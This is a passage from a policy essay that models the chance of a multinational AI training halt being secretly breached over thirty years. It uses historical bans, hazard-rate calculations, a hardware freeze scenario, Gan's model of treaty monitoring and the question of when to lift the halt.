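| Whaling | None | Other meat | High | A few fleets | Strong, but not in Japan |
| Civil supersonic flight | Little | Slower aircraft | Very high | A few manufacturers | Weak |
| Gene-edited babies | None so far | Embryo screening | Low until someone talks | Thousands of laboratories | Very strong |
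| AI halt, first years | Very high | Existing AI models | High for large sites | A few states and companies | Weak |
| AI halt after thirty years | Very high | Existing AI models | Low | Possibly thousands of groups | Unknown |

Bans are hardest to keep among states when the technology has military value. Apart from the disputes over whaling, all the known large-scale violations by governments in the table's cases involve weapons. Biological weapons may have stayed rare outside the Soviet Union partly because generals doubted their usefulness, since germs act slowly and can infect one's own troops. A superintelligence that its makers could control would have neither drawback, so an AI halt is more like the nuclear case than the biological one.

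A substitute reduces the temptation to break a ban if it provides most of what people wanted from the banned technology. Under an AI halt, ordinary users could keep existing models, which would be a fairly good substitute. A government that wanted a decisive advantage over its rivals would still be tempted, because no legal model could provide one.

Visibility probably explains most of the difference between the two secret violations. Each took place inside a country that had joined the relevant treaty, but atmospheric measurements exposed the Chinese CFC makers within a few years, while the Soviet weapons laboratories stayed hidden until an insider defected. It also mattered that China's leaders had little to gain from illegal foam and could stop it without embarrassment, whereas the Soviet leadership had ordered the violation itself. Forbidden AI training would resemble the CFC case if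 small companies did it, though it would be harder to detect, and would be more like the Soviet case if a great power did it.

An AI halt would be easier to sustain at first, because only a few states and companies can train frontier models. As training gets cheaper, more actors will be able to do it. The nuclear record is encouraging, because dozens of states could have built a bomb and did not. But states have alliances, trade and territory to lose, and a small private group may have none of these.

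A halt on AI lacks stigma more than any other feature of long-lived bans. Kemp hopes to strengthen the norm against nuclear weapons, and points out that the few dictators who built chemical weapons became outcasts. Such norms mostly grew out of visible suffering, at Hiroshima or in the gas attacks of the First World War. AI is popular, and a successful halt would prevent the disaster that might make people horrified by it. A smaller, early accident could help create that stigma, as could decades in which children grew up believing that decent people do not train frontier models.

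None of these bans had to hold without a single failure while the banned technology got cheaper every year. Nuclear weapons come closest, because enrichment got much cheaper and each new nuclear state added to the danger. Yet the world has lived with the three that followed India. The draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares the danger of one superintelligence built outside the treaty to that of a mass thermonuclear exchange. By that standard, even the NPT would have failed three times since 1974. Gene editing also became cheap while most governments banned its use on future children, but the first breach of that ban affected three children rather than everyone.

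Governments also strengthened the surviving bans after violations exposed their weaknesses. The discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme in 1991 led the IAEA to seek wider inspection powers, and the Khan affair led the Security Council to require every state to tighten its export controls. Governments enforcing an AI halt might have no chance to learn from the first completed breach. Their inspectors would have to learn from attempts they stopped in time and from smaller violations, such as missing chips or unreported training runs. Governments would therefore need to investigate these incidents as seriously as they would a disaster, and publish what they found.

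## Calculating the chance of a breach over thirty years

If one breach could be fatal, even a small yearly risk matters, because it adds up. The hazard rate is the chance per year of a breach, given that none has happened yet. Adding up the hazard rate over T years gives the total hazard, H(T). The chance of at least one breach in that time is

P(T) = 1 − exp(−H(T))

where exp is the exponential function. At a constant 1% a year, the total hazard over thirty years is 0.3 and the chance of a breach is about 26%. To keep the thirty-year chance below 10%, governments would have to hold the rate to about 0.35% a year.

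### Building the rate from its parts

A constant rate is a poor fit for a halt during which forbidden training gets cheaper. It helps to split the rate into parts that people can argue about separately:

hazard rate = (actors who can afford a run × chance each tries in a year × chance an attempt finishes unstopped) + yearly chance of political collapse

Suppose 25 states and companies could afford a dangerous training run, each has a 0.2% chance of trying in a given year, and inspectors stop nine attempts in ten. There would then be one attempt every twenty years on average, and successful attempts would occur at a rate of 0.5% a year. The calculation treats the risk of political collapse as constant because it depends much less on the price of chips. Political collapse includes open withdrawal, a war between the moratorium's founders and similar events.

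Falling costs can raise all three parts inside the brackets. More actors can afford a run, each has more reason to try, and a smaller site is harder to find. One exponent, e, can stand for these effects together:

rate in year t = starting rate × (starting cost / cost in year t)^e

If e is 0, the cost doesn't affect the rate. If e is 1, halving the cost doubles the rate. If e is 0.2, the rate rises by 58% each time the cost falls tenfold. That could happen if a tenfold fall in cost brought in 26% more actors and raised each attempt's chance of finishing by 26%.

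With h as the yearly gain from hardware and a as the yearly gain from algorithms, the total hazard is

H(T) = starting rate × ((h × a)^(e × T) − 1) / (e × ln(h × a))

### A worked example

Every input in this example is an assumption. The rate starts at 0.5% a year, e is 0.2, and the example leaves out political collapse. Hardware either stays the same or improves 1.49-fold a year, the recent trend that Epoch AI measured. Algorithms improve 1.2-fold, 1.6-fold or threefold a year, depending on how well research controls work.

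| Algorithmic gain a year | Chance of a breach in 30 years, hardware improving | Chance in 30 years, hardware frozen | Year the chance passes 50%, hardware improving | Year it passes 50%, hardware frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 74% | 24% | 24 | 49 |
| 1.6 | over 99% | 57% | 19 | 28 |
| 3.0 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 12–13 | 16 |

In the top row, with hardware improving, the cost falls by a factor of 1.788 a year. Raising that to the power of 0.2 gives 1.123, so the hazard rate grows by about 12% a year and reaches 16% by year thirty. The total hazard over the thirty years is 1.36. With hardware frozen, the rate grows by less than 4% a year and ends at 1.5%, for a total of 0.27.

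A hardware freeze therefore makes more difference the more slowly algorithms improve. The hazard rate depends on the product of the hardware and algorithmic gains, so each gain's share of the growth is proportional to its logarithm. If algorithms improve 1.2-fold a year, hardware accounts for 69% of the growth, and with hardware frozen the chance of a breach reaches 50% 25 years later. If algorithms improve threefold a year, hardware accounts for only 27% of the growth. The hazard rate then grows by a quarter every year even with hardware frozen, and the freeze delays the 50% date by about three years.

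The top row probably exaggerates what a freeze would achieve, because chips would improve more slowly during a halt even without a freeze. If price-performance grew by 33% a year, the thirty-year chance of a breach would be 56% rather than 74%. At 15% a year, it would be 37%. A freeze might also begin with a drop in prices as rival chipmakers competed away Nvidia's profit margin. A fivefold drop would raise the chance of a breach under a freeze from 24% to 31%. A freeze could therefore reduce the chance by anywhere from a few percentage points to about 50.

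The results also depend on whether research controls can hold algorithmic progress to 1.2-fold a year, about six times slower than the historical trend. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the AI Futures Project's scenario, quotes the scenario's alternative, Plan S, in which all major countries ban AI research, the research becomes as taboo as human cloning, and progress slows at least tenfold. A tenfold slowdown would hold algorithmic progress to about 1.12-fold a year and lower the chances in the top row to 63% and 19%. The reviewer doubts that a taboo would be enough and expects a tenfold slowdown to need "fairly massive and intrusive AI-assisted surveillance". AI would also have to be good enough to enforce the ban but not yet so advanced that it was too late to slow it, and the reviewer thinks the period when both are true may be short.

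### Which assumptions matter most

The next table changes one assumption at a time and keeps algorithms at 1.2-fold a year.

| Assumption changed | Hardware improving | Hardware frozen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 24% |
| e = 0.1 | 33% | 18% |
| e = 0.4 | nearly 100% | 42% |
| Starting rate 0.1% | 24% | 5% |
| Starting rate 0.25% | 49% | 13% |
| Starting rate 1% | 93% | 42% |
| Starting rate 2.5% | over 99% | 74% |
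| Inspectors stop 99% of attempts, not 90% | 13% | 3% |

If hardware keeps improving, e matters most for a given proportional change, because it compounds every year. Halving e lowers the chance of a breach to 33%, while halving the starting rate lowers it only to 49%. If hardware is frozen, costs fall so slowly that the starting rate matters more than e. The starting rate is also harder to estimate. Informed people could easily differ by a factor of 25, which is enough to move the chance under a freeze from 5% to 74%. On these assumptions, a freeze reduces risk about as much as cutting the starting rate to a fifth.

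Better detection directly lowers the rate of breaches, but a high detection rate is hard to maintain as secret projects get faster. Suppose inspectors are equally likely to find a project in any month it runs, and catch 90% of projects that take three years. They would catch only 54% of one-year projects and 23% of four-month projects. If every project took one year instead of three, the chance of a breach over thirty years with hardware frozen would rise from 24% to 72%.

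This is the reasoning behind *AI Breakout Time*, a 2026 essay that proposes designing a pause around the time a violator would need. It follows the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. The essay recommends planning for two to three years, because estimates are uncertain and institutions need at least one year to react. If someone leaked a more efficient algorithm, the authorities would lower the permitted level of AI or the number of chips one owner may hold, and might even delete the most capable existing models. These changes would lower e in the hazard model by keeping the chance of finishing unstopped from rising. But open models would limit how far governments could push the starting point back, and the new limits would not apply to unregistered chips.

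A single exponent also ignores a difference between the two cost trends. Cheaper chips let more people afford a training run. Better algorithms do too, but they also reduce the number of chips a run needs, which leaves fewer for inspectors to find. The exponent for algorithms may therefore need to be higher. With 0.3 for algorithms and 0.1 for hardware, the thirty-year chance of a breach is 57% if hardware improves and 32% if it is frozen. The freeze still lowers the chance, but by half as much as in the original example.

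### What the nuclear record suggests

The spread of nuclear weapons offers a rough check on these numbers. Of the ten states in Bleek's count that acquired them, seven had done so by 1974, when India held its first test. Three more followed in the next 52 years, a rate of about 6% a year. If an AI moratorium were breached at that rate, the chance of a breach in thirty years would be 82%. With only three events, the true rate could plausibly be from 1% to 17% a year, which gives a thirty-year chance of between 30% and 99%.

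The starting rate of 0.5% is thus less than a tenth of the nuclear rate. The gap arises because the worked example assumes one attempt every twenty years and a 10% success rate, whereas the projects Hymans counted after 1970 began about once every four or five years, and three in ten succeeded. Supporters of a halt could argue in defense of these figures that governments would watch for violations much more closely if they believed a violation could kill everyone. Governments that did not believe this would probably do no better than they have with nuclear weapons.

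The nuclear record helps even less in choosing e. Between 1945 and 1974 a new nuclear state appeared about every four years, and since then about every seventeen, although enriching uranium became far cheaper. Attributing the slowdown to cost alone would make e negative, but alliances and bad management probably outweighed the effect of lower costs. We can't know how many more states would have stayed out if enrichment had remained expensive.

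We also can't use the nuclear record to estimate the rate for private groups, since none has ever built a nuclear weapon. Gene editing is a closer comparison for them. There has been one known breach in the fourteen years since CRISPR was introduced, or about 7% a year, which is close to the nuclear figure. But a single case is consistent with a very wide range of rates.

Political collapse could matter more than anything in the table. A constant 1% annual risk of collapse would raise the thirty-year chance from 74% to 81% if hardware keeps improving and from 24% to 44% if it is frozen. One forecaster who favours slowing AI gives an international deal a much higher risk, a 35–40% chance of dissolving or becoming badly impaired within five years. If that risk stayed constant, it would exceed 90% over thirty years, even with no secret projects. The risk might fall, because agreements that survive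 their early years may become more stable. A hardware freeze would do little to prevent a collapse, but it would leave countries with fewer and weaker chips if one happened.

### Uncertainty about the rate, linked failures and a floor on cost

Using a single best guess for each input is misleading when the inputs are this uncertain. Suppose starting rates of 0.1%, 0.5% and 2.5% are equally likely. Averaged over the three, the thirty-year chance of a breach with hardware frozen is about 35%, compared with 24% from the single best guess. With hardware improving, the average is 66% rather than 74%, because the chance at the highest rate cannot exceed 100% and so cannot offset the much lower chance at the lowest rate.

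Uncertainty about algorithmic progress makes the outlook worse. If algorithms are equally likely to improve by a factor of 1.2, 1.6 or 3 a year, the average chance of a breach over thirty years is 91% if hardware keeps improving and 60% if it is frozen. A hardware freeze would therefore still reduce the average risk considerably, even though it would do almost nothing at one of these rates.

Time without a breach is evidence that the rate is low. If the three starting rates were equally likely at first and hardware kept improving, twenty years without a breach would cut the probability of the highest rate from 33% to 8%. That is little reassurance about the future, because the rate would have grown tenfold over those years. Governments would also need to be sure that there had been no breach, since a secret project still under way would look the same as no project.

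In the model, each attempt is independent, but failures can have a common cause. A new training method published online would help every group at once. If the computing power needed fell 250-fold in year fifteen, the thirty-year chance of a breach with hardware frozen would rise from 24% to 46%. A crisis between the United States and China could remove inspectors and also make both countries more likely to attempt illicit training. If such a crisis happens once in fifty years on average and brings a 50% chance of a breach, it adds as much risk as a constant 1% a year, so an estimate based only on ordinary years would miss most of the danger. However, for a given average number of breaches, the chance of at least one is lower if they tend to cluster.

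The estimates would be considerably lower if staff and data, rather than computing, set a minimum cost for training. If a run that costs $1 billion today could never cost less than $1 million, the hazard rate could rise only to 2% a year. With hardware improving, the chance of a breach over thirty years would then be 39% instead of 74%. Even with algorithms improving threefold a year, it would be about 43% with hardware improving and 42% with hardware frozen. The hazard rate could still keep rising, though, if forbidden training got harder to detect after it stopped getting cheaper.

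A hardware freeze can be valuable even if algorithms improve quickly, provided they soon reach a limit. Suppose they improve threefold a year for about five years, until the billion-dollar run needs only 10^24 operations, and can then improve no further. After that, only better hardware can lower the cost, so a freeze cuts the thirty-year chance of a breach from 84% to 34%.

### Gan's model of a shrinking response time

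No published model appears to estimate the chance of a breach over several decades. The closest, *Agreements Have a Clock* by the economist Li Gan (2026), models how long two rival countries would both prefer keeping a pause on frontier AI to cheating. In the model, one country is six months behind the other, and both keep their AI at a fixed level while their stocks of chips keep growing.

The growing stock of chips undermines the agreement. If the follower secretly resumed work at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up with the leader. After a year of full compliance it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. The gap between the two countries' AI systems has not changed, but the leader has less time to discover the cheating and respond.

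Gan works out how much monitoring this requires:

1. Each country values the pause at 2.5, an open race at 1.0 and successful cheating at 3.2. These are chosen values, not measurements.
2. A cheat caught in time ends up in the open race. Cheating therefore stops being attractive once the chance of being caught reaches 32%.
3. The shorter the response time, the more intensive the monitoring has to be to reach 32%.
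4. Neither country will pay more for monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from having a pause instead of a race.

At the monitoring cost Gan assumes, the two limits meet when the response time falls to 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. After that, monitoring good enough to deter cheating costs more than the pause is worth to either country.

Halving the cost of monitoring extends the period to at least 31.8 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable. If computing power doubles every three months instead of every six, the period shrinks to 10.9 months. It also shrinks when the rivals are more alike. A follower with as much computing power as the leader, but still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months, and at Gan's baseline cost no agreement could start. A halt led by the United States and China would therefore be harder to start and sustain if their computing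 power became more equal.

These dates follow from invented values for what each country wants, and they mark the point at which one kind of bargain stops being worthwhile. Gan stresses that they are not estimates of how long a treaty would last. A government might keep its word for other reasons, or cheat much earlier. A 32% chance of being caught might deter cheating, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. A halt that cannot survive one breach would therefore need much more monitoring than the minimum in Gan's model.

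The model supports limiting chips more strongly than the hazard calculation does. Response times shrink only because computing power grows during the pause, so a cap that kept the total stock constant would stop them shrinking. This assumes that algorithms don't improve in the meantime, since better ones would also shorten the catch-up time. Gan also compares two ways of slowing the follower. Halving the growth of its research capacity, a stand-in for hardware controls, lengthens the initial catch-up time by 1.3 months, compared with 2.9 months for halving the rate at which it picks up the leader's ideas.

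### When to stop waiting

To decide when to lift the halt, a government has to weigh the rising risk of a breach against the danger of lifting it. Earlier work on timing compares these two kinds of risk. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) describes a 2021 model by Binder in which the best time to build superintelligence is when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the rate at which background dangers accumulate. Bostrom's own models make a similar comparison for people alive today, counting ordinary deaths among the harms of delay. In these models, long delays are best mainly when the initial risk is high and safety improves fairly slowly. A short wait is enough if safety improves very fast, and waiting achieves little if safety hardly improves.

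A breach can be added to this framework as a danger that grows over time. It is worth waiting another year as long as

fall in the risk of lifting over the year > hazard rate × (risk from a breach − risk from lifting now)

The left side is the benefit of another year of preparation, and the right side is the chance that a breach comes first, multiplied by how much worse a breach would be than lifting the halt deliberately. If a breach would be no more dangerous than a planned ending, the risk of a breach is not a reason to end the halt sooner.

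Suppose lifting the halt today would carry a 50% risk of catastrophe, and research cuts the remaining risk by about 5% each year. Suppose also that a breach leads to catastrophe 60% of the time and otherwise turns out as well as a successful planned ending. If algorithms improve 1.2-fold a year, the total risk of catastrophe for each planned end date is as follows.

| Planned end of the halt | Hardware improving | Hardware frozen |
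|---|---|---|
| Now | 50% | 50% |
| Year 10 | 33% | 32% |
| Year 20 | 32% | 24% |
| Year 30 | 47% | 23% |

If hardware keeps improving, the best time to end the moratorium is about year 16, with a total risk of 30%. A government that kept it in place for thirty years under those conditions would lose most of the moratorium's benefit. If hardware is frozen, the best time is about year 27, with a total risk of 23%, and ending a few years earlier or later makes little difference.

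Someone who cares only about their own survival would stop sooner, because they might die of something else while waiting. With Carlsmith's figures for ordinary deaths and other existential risks, the best times to stop fall to about 12.5 and 17.5 years.

No one knows how fast the risk of lifting the moratorium would fall. Gan's scenario assumes that the first country to build highly advanced AI also ends the danger from the other country's AI. Under that assumption, a one-year mutual pause for safety research cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 27%, and a three-year pause cuts it to 2.3%. Progress that fast would make a thirty-year halt pointless. Without the assumption, even a two-year pause leaves a 79% risk.

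Bostrom also argues for deciding based on evidence rather than fixing a date in advance. In one of Bostrom's models, developers test a finished system repeatedly and deploy it earlier if it keeps passing. This suits a pause just before deployment, when there is a system to test. Under a long halt, nobody is allowed to build that system, so governments would have to use smaller models and theory to judge the risk of lifting the halt. They could still update the hazard rate using the number of missing chips, the number of attempted breaches inspectors had stopped, and the efficiency of the latest training methods.

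The year-by-year rule fails when a halt is meant to last until brain emulation works, because most of the benefit arrives at the end. Suppose the risk of catastrophe from lifting the halt stays at 50% until an emulation works in year thirty, then drops to 5%. In any single year before that, waiting seems to gain nothing. Over the whole period, the total risk of catastrophe is 18% if hardware is frozen. If hardware keeps improving, it is 46%, hardly better than lifting the halt at once. A government therefore has to compare the whole remaining wait with lifting the halt now.

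The same comparison shows how long a delay in emulation a hardware freeze could justify. If the freeze pushed emulation back to year forty, the total risk would be 25%, still far below 46%. With hardware frozen, the chance of a breach would not reach 74%, the thirty-year figure with hardware improving, until about year 66. That break-even point moves to about year 54 if chips would have improved by only 33% a year without a freeze. Both break-even years depend on holding algorithmic progress to 1.2-fold a year, and on the freeze delaying emulation rather than making it unaffordable.

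A government that reviewed the halt in year twenty should look only at the years ahead. If scientists then expected emulation to take another ten years, the chance of a breach during those years would be 62% if hardware kept improving and 12% if it were frozen. Each extra year of delay in the emulation project would add far more risk if hardware kept improving, since by year thirty the hazard rate would be 16% a year and still rising.
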